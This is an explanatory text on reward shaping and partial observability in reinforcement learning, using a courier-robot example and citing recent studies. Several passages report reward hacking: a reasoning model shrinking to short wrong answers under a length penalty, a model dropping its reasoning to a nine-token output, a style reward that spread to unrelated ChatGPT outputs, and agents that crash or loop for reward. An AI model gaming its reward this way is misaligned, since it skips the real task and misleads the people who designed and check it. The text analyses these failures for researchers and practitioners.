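### Ending early

Penalties create the opposite problem. If a designer thinks the courier is too slow and raises the charge from 0.1 to 1 per step, the returns for a parcel 100 steps away become:

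| Behaviour | Charge of 0.1 per step | Charge of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver on step 100 | −2.6 | −59.7 |
| Have a collision on step 1 | −50.1 | −51 |
| Stay parked forever | −10 | −100 |

With the higher per-step penalty, the robot gets more total reward by colliding immediately than by making the delivery, because a collision ends the episode and stops the penalties. The same is true for every destination more than 80 steps away, if there is something to hit nearby. The robot still delivers to closer destinations, so tests on short trips would not reveal the problem.

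A collision penalty above 99 would prevent this, since the charges can never total more than 100. Nearly all the penalties derived earlier from acceptable collision rates are far above that. The designer's original −50 was already too small, but it didn't cause this problem until someone changed a different row of the table.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, report a language model that learned to stop too soon. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.3 × length / limit, plus a format reward. The limit was 8,192 tokens. On a standard set of 500 test problems, the results were:

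| Training step | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 400 | 86.8% | 3,279 |
| 1,200 | 68.0% | 561 |

The numbers don't quite fit the pattern of the courier's collision. Putting the test averages into the reward formula, and ignoring format, gives roughly 0.68 before training, 0.75 at step 400 and 0.66 at the end. The final model therefore scores worse under its own reward function than the model at step 400, and slightly worse than the untrained one. These figures are rough, because the training problems and length limits differed from those in the test, but they suggest that the length penalty alone didn't make very short answers the best policy.

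Lee and colleagues attribute this to the way GRPO normalises rewards within a group of answers. If every answer in a group is wrong, only length makes their rewards differ. Two wrong answers of 4,000 and 4,100 tokens then get the same advantages as a right answer and a wrong one would, although their rewards differ by less than 0.004. Training therefore pushes the model towards shorter wrong answers as strongly as it would push it towards right ones, however small the length penalty is.

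Giving a brevity bonus only to correct answers helped, but not reliably. One of two training runs ended with 84.4% accuracy and 2,255 tokens, while the other fell to 59.6% and 591 tokens. Lee and colleagues then kept this rule but measured length against a budget based on the model's recent answers, and reduced the bonus whenever accuracy dropped. This version reached 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, although accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These results come from one small model and very few runs.

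A model can also drop its reasoning when a reward covers only the format and the final answer. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used such a reward to train a model to pick the better of two research ideas. After about 23,000 steps, the outputs grew very long and the reward dropped sharply. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the required format and the answer, and the reward returned to its earlier level. The paper calls this reward hacking, which is fair if the designers wanted the reasoning, for example so that people could check it, but the reward gave no credit for it.

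### Which way the agent leans depends on how episodes end

A positive reward on every step encourages the agent to keep the episode going, and a negative one encourages it to finish. Whether that is good depends on what finishing means:

| | Episode ends in success | Episode ends in failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive reward per step** | The agent may stall, like the courier in mid-corridor | The agent tries to survive, as when balancing a bicycle |
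| **Negative reward per step** | The agent hurries | The agent may fail on purpose, like the courier that crashes |

Many tasks, including the courier's, have both kinds of ending, so neither a bonus nor a penalty is automatically safe, and the designer has to check how large it is.

*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample reward of +10 for reaching the goal of a grid and −1 for any other step. If reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, the −1 only favours short routes. If the grid also has a pit that ends the episode with no extra penalty, an agent far enough from the goal earns more total reward by jumping in.

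For the same reason, adding a constant to every reward can change the task. An engineer might add 0.3 to all the courier's rewards so that fewer of them are negative. If episodes never ended, this would add 30 to every policy's return and leave their order unchanged. But a robot that delivers on step 20 ends the episode and receives the extra 0.3 only 20 times, so its return rises from 6.4 to 11.9. The parked robot receives it forever, so its return rises from −10 to 20.

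A language model ends the episode by giving an answer. Yeo and colleagues found that the model reasoned longer as they lowered the reward for correct answers relative to the reward for wrong ones. They interpret this as a trained aversion to risk, in which the ratio of the two rewards determines how confident the model must be for answering to be worthwhile. This threshold is the same kind of indifference point as the one for the collision penalty, applied to the decision to stop reasoning. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for not answering, the break-even confidence is 50%. If the reward for a wrong answer is −4, it is 80%.

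The sign of the final reward can affect answer length even when the reward has no length term. Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a small model on four problems that it always got wrong, so every answer received −0.5. The return was the same for short and long answers, but the answers grew longer. PPO averages its loss over the tokens of an answer, and with the usual settings the total effect of the final reward stays about the same whatever the answer's length. A wrong answer that is ten times as long therefore has about a tenth of the loss per token. For correct answers, the same averaging favours short ones. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, which used GRPO, training without a length term also cut average answer length by 26%, with no loss of accuracy. A change in answer length during training therefore does not necessarily mean that the reward function favours longer or shorter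 answers.

### A style bonus that spread

Shaping terms can affect behaviour in situations where the designer never applied them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for one optional personality, "Nerdy". Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

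OpenAI used a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets, this reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same tasks without those words. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but during training the words also became more common with the personality off, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs as examples in later training, which reinforced the pattern.

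OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which showed the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit to its coding tool's prompt.

A bonus meant for one goal can also change how a multi-goal agent pursues its other goals. If the designer of a courier robot rewards it for driving fast on trips to one distant wing, the robot may well drive faster everywhere, because one policy handles every destination. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each additional shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit.

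### When a per-step cost belongs in the reward

A per-step penalty is legitimate if it reflects the use of something the designer would still want to save once the agent had fully learned the task. The courier's electricity qualifies, and so do a language model's tokens, since each one takes computing time and reasoning models often write thousands per problem. A penalty meant only to make the robot hurry does not qualify. It also counts delay twice, because the discount already takes 1% off the delivery reward for each step.

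Even a penalty for something that really matters has to be the right size. The designer can check this by imagining that the robot can decline a parcel, which ends the episode with a return of 0. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, a robot that never collides with anything would accept parcels for doors up to 69 steps away and decline the rest. With a penalty of 1 per step, it would decline anything more than 9 steps away. If the designer wants the robot to deliver a parcel 70 steps away, either the penalty is too high or the discount is too steep.

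If a penalty of 1 per step reflected the true harm of a step, turning down distant parcels would be the right decision. The courier that crashed had no action for declining a parcel, so colliding was the way to stop that lost the least reward. Adding such an action would give it a harmless way to stop and let the designer keep the true penalty in the reward.

The penalty should also vary with what it is meant to discourage. A waiting robot usually draws less power than a driving one, so the courier's flat 0.1 is closer to a penalty on time than on electricity use. If energy matters, it would be better to base the penalty on battery readings.

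The same check works for the length penalty used by Lee and colleagues. A penalty of 0.3 for 8,192 tokens makes saving 1,000 tokens worth about 3.7 percentage points of accuracy. That might be a good trade for a homework helper, but few people would accept it for a model that checks drug doses.

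## Guidance that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

The courier that shuttled outside the door earned +1 for each step forward and lost nothing for the step back. An obvious repair is to charge for moving away as well. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out how to do this exactly, allowing for the discount, and proved that the resulting bonus can't change which policy is best. In their method, potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a score Φ(s) (phi), its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra

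F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves.

### Why the payments cancel

Take a run of three steps through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, the extra payments are

step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Every potential in the middle appears twice, with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign on departure, so it drops out of the sum. For a run of T steps, what remains is

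γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends, the first term is 0. In a run that never ends, the term shrinks towards 0 because γᵀ does, as long as the potentials stay within a fixed range. Either way, the shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, whatever the agent does.

The rest of the proof is short. A policy's expected return from s₀ is an average over its possible runs. Each of those runs has gained the same −Φ(s₀), so the average has too:

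V′(s₀) = V(s₀) − Φ(s₀),

where V is the policy's expected return without shaping and V′ its expected return with it. The subtracted number depends on the starting state but not on the policy. The gap between any two policies is therefore the same as before, and so is their ranking, from every starting state. Klassen draws a practical consequence from this: a policy that is nearly the best under the shaped reward is also nearly the best under the original one.

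### The courier and the door

For the courier, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the door. From 20 steps away, the shaping adds 20 to every return:

| Behaviour | True return | With +1 per step closer | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver on step 20 | 6.4 | 24.7 | 26.4 |
| Drive 19 steps, then shuttle forever | −10 | 48.5 | 10 |
| Shuttle from the start | −10 | 40.3 | 10 |
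| Stay parked | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Have a collision on step 1 | −50.1 | −50.1 | −30.1 |

Shuttling is now worth exactly as much as staying parked, and delivering beats both by 16.4, the same margin as under the true reward.

A loop does earn some shaping reward. Moving from 20 steps away to 19 earns 20 − 0.99 × 19 = 1.19, and moving back loses 0.80, so each loop earns about 0.40 after discounting. Even a parked robot collects 0.2 per step. But these amounts add up to only 20, and the robot that delivers collects its 20 sooner. Bahrpeyma's survey of shaping that changes during training, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also corrects the common claim that loops earn nothing.

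The potential can depend on the destination, since the destination stays fixed within a run. The method also extends to rewards with several components, which is the subject of *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017). Shaping can change which outcome a non-linear rule prefers, so the designer should remove the shaping before applying such a rule. In the example with two wings, the product rule preferred (4, 4) to (10, 0). If shaping adds 20 to each total, the products become 576 and 600, and the preference flips.

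### Why other bonuses carry no such guarantee

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of per-step bonus guaranteed to preserve the best policies when the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves or what its true rewards are.

To see roughly why, suppose the total bonus depends on the route. Two corridors lead to the same door, and the bonuses along the first add up to 1 point more than those along the second. If a building's second corridor is better by half a point without the bonuses, adding them sends the robot down the wrong corridor. A designer who knows the building can rule such cases out, which is why a small enough bonus for progress was harmless in the shuttling example.

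Under extra assumptions, other forms of guidance also leave the best behaviour unchanged. Bahrpeyma describes reward matching, which allows any bonus in an episodic task as long as later penalties fully cancel it before the episode ends. The penalty must grow with the delay because later rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after ten steps requires a penalty of about 1.11.

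### The end of the episode, and the discount

The potential must be 0 wherever an episode stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example that breaks this rule, with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ at 0.99, the agent gets 990 for entering the first and 109.9 for entering the second, so it learns to prefer the ending with no reward. Dropping the shaping reward on the last step doesn't help, because the potentials of the states just before the two endings can differ in the same way.

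Suppose again that the courier may decline a parcel for a return of 0. Declining is the right choice for a door 80 steps away, since delivering has a true return of about −1. If the potential is set to 0 after declining, the shaped returns are 80 for declining and about 79 for delivering, so declining is still better. If the designer mistakenly leaves the potential at −80, the shaped return for declining falls to 0.8 and the courier chooses to deliver.

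Reaching a time limit also counts as an ending. Grześ sets the potential to 0 at the state where a run stops, while the same state keeps its usual potential in other runs. Skipping this correction matters little when the time limit is long. With a discount of 0.99, the leftover term is about 4% of the final potential after 324 steps, but 37% after 100 steps.

*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) points out that the shaping formula must also use the agent's own discount, γ. If the formula leaves γ out and rewards the plain change in distance, the middle terms no longer cancel, because the agent discounts the term for leaving each state more than the term for reaching it. A courier that can decline parcels would then decline every delivery of more than 32 steps, although the true reward favours deliveries of up to 69 steps.

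### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this is safe if each potential is the one in force when the agent visited the state:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times of arrival in s and s′. The potential need not ever settle down. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep refining a potential that comes from a model trained on images and text. If that model misjudges a state, the agent may learn more slowly, but the ranking of policies stays the same.

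Fading out a potential requires the same care. For a weight w that falls over time, Bahrpeyma gives the correct payment as γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), with the new weight w′ on the arriving state. Under the more natural formula, w × (γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)), the payments no longer cancel if the weight changes during an episode. Suppose the weight drops from 1 to 0 when the courier robot is 5 steps from the door. Under the natural formula the payments stop, so the total depends on how close the robot was at that point. Under the correct formula the robot receives one last payment of 5, which removes that dependence. Changing the weight only between episodes also avoids the problem.

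Some algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later. If the software updates the potential of the state the agent entered in a stored step but not that of the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential is sound at that moment, but Bahrpeyma warns that the agent then learns from rewards that keep changing.

### Potentials from information the agent can't see

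During training, engineers often know more than the agent does. For example, they may have a full map of the building when the robot has only its cameras. The proof still holds if they use the map to compute the extra rewards. These rewards cancel along every run, whatever the agent observed, so the ranking of policies stays the same, even for memoryless policies. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) make this argument in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* for agents that see a small patch of a grid while the potential comes from the whole map. However, neither the agent nor its critic, the network that estimates future reward, can predict these extra rewards exactly.

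*Rewarding DINO* (2026) takes a stricter view of a related case. It computes potentials for a robot from images, which show only part of the state, and concludes that the guarantee does not apply. The original theorem assumes a potential that depends on the state, but the cancellation only requires that the number added on arrival is the number subtracted on the next departure, and that the final number is 0. A score computed once per image and used for both steps meets this requirement, even if the image is misleading.

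### Learning speed

The theorem concerns which policies are best, and a training run may never reach them. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn faster or behave safely during training.

A well-chosen potential should speed up learning. If each state's potential were the best return achievable from it, the best action would always have an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action a negative one. The courier robot, 20 steps from the door, would earn 0 for driving on, −0.16 for staying put and −0.33 for driving away, so it could recognise a mistake after one step. Klassen therefore suggests choosing a potential that approximates the best return.

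Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested two potentials on 9-by-9 grids. A line of lava or a wall with one opening separated the agent from its goal, and stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal and the other the shortest open path. They trained agents without memory using PPO, with ten runs per condition and 3 million steps per run. The table gives the success rate averaged over training:

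| Task and field of view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Bonus for progress, no charge for retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 cells | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 cells | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |
| Wall, 7 × 7 cells | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 cells | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |

None of the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus learned the task, and the agents ended up moving in loops. The shortest-path potential helped a lot with lava, where unshaped agents mostly failed because they couldn't find the opening. The straight-line potential, which often points straight at the lava, gave no clear benefit. With a wall and the wider view, unshaped agents already did well, so shaping had little room to improve the results.

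In the last row, shaping made learning worse. Three of the ten shortest-path runs got stuck in loops and never learned, while all the unshaped runs succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward an agent receives for standing still far from the goal, like the 0.2 that the parked courier receives. They reversed its sign by adding a constant to the potential, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

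Shaping also made early training more dangerous. With the wider view, the share of training episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava was 22.5% without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. This happened because the potential is zero at the end of an episode. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so stepping into lava earns +0.5 at once, while the best step forward earns about +0.12. Stepping into lava gains nothing over the whole episode, but an agent that has seldom reached the goal has little evidence of that.

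The courier has the same problem on long trips. If it has a collision 60 steps from the door, that step earns −50.1 + 60 = +9.9, compared with about 1.5 for a step forward. Delivering from there would earn about 61 in total, so the collision is still much worse, but a half-trained robot may not have learned that yet. Raising all the potentials by 60, except at the end of an episode, restores the collision's reward to −50.1, but it also changes the reward for the final step of a delivery to 9.9 − 59 = −49.1. Both versions rank all policies the same way, but neither looks easy to learn from.

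Even a perfect potential may not help in practice. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) trained PPO on a trading game with a known exact solution and used the true best returns as the potential. Across five pairs of runs, the average payoff rose by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, so the effect could easily be zero or negative. The rewards for single steps also varied about 75% more. In a grid world in *RECREG* (2026), automatically generated potentials led one algorithm to a poorer policy and another to a safe policy that earned nothing.

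These tasks are small, and the results depend on the algorithm and its settings. Still, a designer who adds a potential should train a few agents without it for comparison, and count collisions during training as well as at the end.

### Measuring and repairing event bonuses

Event bonuses seldom have the potential-based form. Urgun and Gungor developed a method for them called incentive-aware reward repair, which measures what the bonuses encourage and has a language model rewrite them.

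For the cooking game Overcooked, the method replays a recorded moment from a game twice in the simulator. In one replay a cook acts, for example by picking up a soup, and in the other the cook stays still. The difference in reward is the incentive to act. If the difference is positive for picking up a worthless soup, a bonus needs attention. The language model uses these measurements and the training records to revise the reward program, then tests it in short runs. The final choice depends only on the game's own score, without any bonuses.

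In one kitchen, a counter separates the two cooks, so one must pass ingredients to the other. Agents trained on the game's built-in bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, all of them worthless. The repair went through these stages:

| Reward program | Incentive to pick up a worthless soup | Score in one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| Penalties for worthless soups | −0.50 | 0.0 |
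| Shared credit for adding ingredients | +0.01 | 110.7 |
| Pickup incentive made negative | −0.01 | 111.3 |
| Credit for the supplier when a cook picks up a good soup | −0.01 | 128.7 |

Removing the bad incentive did not help by itself, because the cooks then had too little guidance towards a good soup. The large gain came with the third program, which also rewarded the cook who supplied the ingredients. In a separate test, Urgun and Gungor gave all the credit for adding ingredients to the cook at the pot, without changing the team's total. The score fell to 0.4, and the supplier largely stopped supplying ingredients.

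In new training runs, the repaired reward averaged 87.2, compared with 65.6 for a hand-written reward and 37.3 for one the same language model found by searching without the measurements. The lead over the hand-written reward is uncertain because each reward had only five runs. Doubling the training time narrowed the lead over a simpler language-model search from 22 points to 5.

A second game shows that a potential-based hint isn't necessarily a good one. Two agents had to collect food together, and the hand-written reward was a discounted change in each agent's distance to its nearest food. Agents learned faster with this reward but finished at 0.664 of the maximum score, against 0.704 without shaping. That difference is well within the variation between runs. The measurements showed that the reward encouraged an agent to approach its own nearest food even when that took the pair further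 from a shared target. Agents trained with the repaired reward, which discouraged this, reached 0.882.

Repair comes with no proof that the best policy stays the same. None of the changing shaping methods that Bahrpeyma reviewed both selects its bonuses by measured performance and guarantees unchanged best policies. A designer who can write down a sensible potential therefore has a reason to start with it, and to use measurements like these to find out what it encourages from one step to the next.

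### Fading out the bonus, or starting from a good policy

Another approach is to use an ordinary bonus early in training and reduce it to zero. The agent finishes training on the true reward function, so the bonus no longer affects which policy is best, but what the agent learned earlier may still hinder it. For example, a courier that spent most of its training shuttling outside the door has made few deliveries, so when the bonus disappears it has to find the door almost from scratch.

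Advice can also guide the agent temporarily without entering the reward. According to Bahrpeyma, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method in 2015 that turns any advice into a changing potential, and claimed that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the method could change the best policy, and that correcting it removed much of its benefit. In their replacement, the advice directly influences which action the agent chooses, and this influence shrinks to zero. Under the method's conditions, the agent reaches a best policy even if the advice was bad, though bad advice can still cause collisions before its influence ends.

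Knox and colleagues suggested starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well as a way to train under a large collision penalty. This leaves the reward unchanged and, in the simplest setting, is close to potential-based shaping. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for an agent that keeps a table of estimated returns and compares actions only by the differences between those estimates, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding that potential to the initial estimates. Devlin and Kudenko showed that this equivalence fails once the potential changes during training, and it doesn't automatically hold for neural networks.

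With a good starting policy, the courier robot makes deliveries from the first day and has fewer collisions while it learns. Someone has to supply that policy, perhaps from recorded drives or an ordinary route planner. A planner with a map of the building can compute the shortest path to every door, so it can also provide the potential.

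## Why a reward that depends on hidden information looks random

Potentials computed from a map that the robot can't see are harmless, because the rewards they add cancel over each run. Rewards for outcomes don't cancel, and if one depends on information missing from the observation, the robot gets different amounts for the same action in what looks like the same situation.

Suppose some of the courier's parcels are fragile, and the label is on a side that its camera can't see. To keep the sums short, leave out energy, collisions and discounting, and let the robot choose only how fast to drive:

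| | Sturdy parcel (70%) | Fragile parcel (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 6 |
| Fast | 10 | −20 |

Anyone who can read the label can predict every reward in this table exactly. The robot can't.

### Averaging over the hidden variable

Let o be the observation, a the action and h the hidden variable, which here is whether the parcel is fragile. The probability of each reward, given only what the robot observes and does, is an average over the values of h:

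p(r | o, a) = Σ p(h | o, a) · p(r | o, h, a), summed over h.

The second factor comes from the reward function, and in the parcel table it is always 0 or 1. The first factor is the share of fragile or sturdy parcels among the occasions when the robot saw o and chose a. If 30% are fragile, driving fast pays 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and its average is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1.

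If there were no labels and a weighted coin toss determined whether each fast trip earned 10 or −20, a single trip would look the same to the robot. Any difference would appear only across several trips, because a label can stay the same from one trip to the next, while each coin toss is independent of the last.

An agent with a memory can use its whole history, meaning everything it has observed, done and received so far. For such an agent the relevant quantity is

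p(r, o′ | history, a) = Σ p(h | history) · p(r, o′ | o, h, a),

where o is the latest observation in the history and o′ is the next one. The agent still faces an MDP, with its observations as the states, exactly when this probability is the same for every history that ends in the same o. Szepesvári (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes*, adds that this must hold however the agent chooses its actions from the past, because a process can have the Markov property under one policy and lack it under another. He also complains that researchers often call an observation a state without checking.

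For a problem to reduce to an MDP, both the reward and the next observation must depend only on the current observation and action. Steckelmacher and Vrancx (2015), in *An Empirical Comparison of Neural Architectures for Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, state this condition only for the reward, which isn't quite enough. For example, if a robot can't see whether a door is locked, the reward for each visible position could be fixed, but the robot's next position would still depend on the lock.

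### A new draw for every parcel

Suppose each parcel is fragile with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A broken parcel then gives the robot no information about the next one, so p(h = fragile | history) is always 0.3. The condition holds, and the robot faces an ordinary MDP. The average reward is 1 for fast and 6 for slow, so slow is best, and no policy with memory can do better than always choosing slow.

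Zhang and Bareinboim (2016) prove a general version of this in *Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders*. If the hidden variables don't carry over from one step to the next, the Markov property still holds, even when they affect both the reward and the next state. The usual equations for the value of a policy also hold, with expected rewards in place of fixed ones.

A robot that could read the label would drive fast with sturdy parcels and slowly with fragile ones, for an average reward of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 per parcel. Hiding the label lowers this average by 2.8, even though the robot's problem is still a valid MDP.

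These averages are right only if the robot chose the actions. Suppose it learns instead from the records of human couriers who read the labels and drive fast only with sturdy parcels. In those records, driving fast always earns a reward of 10 and driving slowly always earns 6. A robot that concludes it should always drive fast will average 1. In the formula, p(h | o, a) has changed because the couriers' choice of a depends on h.

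In Zhang and Bareinboim's example, a physician chooses treatments based partly on the patient's mood and wealth, which also affect the patient's health but are not recorded in the hospital's database. In their simulation, standard learning algorithms did no better than choosing treatments at random, and the physician did worse than random. The algorithms ignored the physician's inclination, which contained information about the hidden variables. Zhang and Bareinboim improved the results by giving the agent that inclination as an input and letting it choose a different treatment.

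### One draw for a whole batch

Now suppose the parcels arrive in batches of five from one sender, and a batch is either all sturdy or all fragile. As before, 30% of batches are fragile. If the robot drives fast at random moments, it records the same averages as before, 1 for fast and 6 for slow. But the best policy is different:

| Policy | Sturdy batch | Fragile batch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
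| Always fast | 50 | −100 | 5 |
| Always slow | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fast once, then adapt | 50 | −20 + 4 × 6 = 4 | 36.2 |
| Read the label | 50 | 30 | 44 |

The first fast trip earns 5 points less on average than a slow one. In 70% of batches, the agent also learns from it that the remaining four parcels are sturdy, and then earns 4 points more on each. This adds 0.7 × 4 × 4 = 11.2 points on average, for a net gain of 6.2. The trial would lose points on average in a batch of two and gain slightly in a batch of three.

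The process is Markov in the full state, which consists of the observation and the label. The observation alone is not a Markov state, because earlier rewards in the same batch also help predict the next one. Before any trial, a fast trip gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.7. That probability rises to 1 after a fast trip in the same batch has given 10, and falls to 0 after one has given −20.

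In *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Hauskrecht (2000) calculates the expected reward for an agent that uses its history by averaging the reward over the possible states, weighted by their probability given that history. If b is the robot's probability that the batch is fragile, a fast trip has an expected reward of 10 − 30b. For a single parcel, fast is better than slow only when b is below about 13%. Using either the full history or the belief state as the state always restores an MDP.

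The policy worth 36.2 depends on how the first trip turned out, so the robot must observe either the reward or the broken parcel. Hauskrecht's history contains observations and actions but not rewards, and many trained agents receive no reward after deployment. If the dispatch office works out the scores overnight, the robot can't adapt within the batch, and the best it can do is 30.

An agent that doesn't adapt can learn the wrong policy from the records of one that does. Under the adaptive policy, the robot makes an average of 3.8 fast trips per batch, which earn 29 points in total, or about 7.6 each. Slow trips earn 6 points each. A robot with no memory, trained on these records, would learn to make only fast trips and would earn 5 points per batch.

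### When the robot's own driving changes the hidden variable

In this example, parcels again vary independently, but fast driving wears the wheels. Once the robot has made any fast trip, a slow trip gives a reward of 2 instead of 6. The workshop fits new wheels after every five trips, and the robot has no sensor for wear.

The average pay for a slow trip now depends on how often the robot drives fast while it is learning:

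| Share of trips driven fast, at random | Average pay for slow |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 |
| 10% | 5.28 |
| 50% | 3.55 |
| 90% | 2.89 |

Each number in this column is the correct reward for "slow" under one policy, so "slow" has no single true reward. A robot that never drives fast would always record a reward of 6, and its observation could be mistaken for a Markov state. This is why Szepesvári's definition covers every policy.

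With 30% of parcels fragile, driving fast earns an average of only 1, so driving slowly looks better in every row. If only 20% are fragile, the average for driving fast rises to 4. A robot that drives fast on half its training trips then averages 4 on fast trips and 3.55 on slow ones, so it settles on driving fast. It earns 20 per set of wheels, although driving slowly throughout would earn 30. Its occasional slow trips mostly earn 2, so driving fast still seems better. A robot that drives fast on only 10% of its training trips averages 5.28 on slow trips and learns to drive slowly.

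### The forgotten past

The robot could work out the state of its wheels by remembering what it had done. *Is this an MDP?* (Szepesvári, 2023) gives another example in which the hidden information depends only on the agent's past, which the agent does not remember. A robot moves between a start position and a goal position and can open or close its gripper. In the simplest version, there is always an object at the start. Closing the gripper there picks it up, and opening the gripper at the goal while holding an object earns a reward of 1. The robot observes its position and whether the gripper is open, but not whether it is holding anything.

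Suppose the robot picks up an object, moves to the goal and opens the gripper, earning a reward of 1. If it then closes the gripper and opens it again, it earns 0. The observation (a closed gripper at the goal) and the action are the same both times. Szepesvári proves that one such pair of histories is enough to show that an observation isn't a Markov state.

The reward in this example is deterministic. A robot could predict every reward if it remembered one extra bit, set when it closes the gripper at the start and cleared when it opens the gripper. Without that bit, the reward for opening the gripper looks random, with probabilities that depend on the robot's policy.

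The robot's movements don't reveal the problem. Its next position and gripper state depend only on the current ones and the action, so without the reward this would be an MDP. Szepesvári uses this example to warn against checking only how the state changes and ignoring the reward.

He also considers a robot that can sense whether its hand is full but not whether an object is waiting at the start. If an object is always there at the start, the observation is a Markov state. If the first object might be missing, the robot's first grab can fail and an identical second grab can succeed, because in this version an object always appears by the next step.

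In a harder version, a new object appears with probability 0.5 after each pickup. Szepesvári concludes that the observation is a Markov state if the first object is also present with probability 0.5. But his transition rule seems to contradict this, because it keeps an empty start position empty until the robot drops something there. A failed grab therefore shows that the next one will fail too.

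### What a learning algorithm settles on

An engineer can run an algorithm designed for MDPs on observations that aren't states, and it may well converge. Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, work out what Q-learning's estimates converge to. They assume a finite number of observations and actions, long-run averages that settle down, and a learning rate that shrinks with the number of visits. For each observation and action, let r*(o, a) be the long-run average reward and p*(o′ | o, a) the long-run frequency of each next observation. The estimates converge to the solution of

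Q(o, a) = r*(o, a) + γ Σ p*(o′ | o, a) · max Q(o′, a′), summed over o′, with the maximum over a′.

This is the usual equation for an MDP, but this MDP is artificial, built from averages under the exploration policy. For the batches of five, random exploration gives averages of 1 and 6, so Q-learning chooses slow and earns 30. Longer training only makes the estimates of those two averages more accurate.

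Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) had proved a similar result for POMDPs in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. In an MDP, Q-learning finds the best policy in the long run however the agent explores, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Singh and colleagues point out that no algorithm can be this independent of exploration under hidden state, because exploration changes how often each hidden state lies behind an observation, as in the example of the worn wheels.

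They also show that learning one step at a time can miss a reward entirely. In their example, two starting points lead to places that look the same, but only one of those places reliably gives a reward of 2 on the next step. TD(0) values each starting point by the observation that follows it, so it gives both the same value. For tasks that end, averaging the returns of whole runs gives the right values.

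Recent work extends the convergence results but doesn't remove the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) replaces the table of estimates with a weighted sum of chosen features. Estimates of a fixed policy's value still converge under suitable conditions. Q-learning may not converge, although it does if the features simply divide the observations into groups. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves that a softened form of Q-learning converges even when the agent's internal state isn't Markov. The algorithm can't remove the loss caused by what that state leaves out, so the paper treats the choice of internal state as a separate problem.

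### Policies without a memory

Singh and colleagues measured how much an agent can lose by acting only on its current observation. Their example has two hidden states that look the same, and two actions. In each state one action is right and the other wrong, and the right action in one state is the wrong one in the other. The right action pays R and moves the agent to the other state. The wrong one pays −R and leaves it where it is. For R = 1 and the courier's usual discount of 0.99, the returns are:

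| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Sees the state and always acts correctly | 100 |
| Alternates between the actions, with a wrong first step | 98 |
| Tosses a fair coin at every step | 0 |
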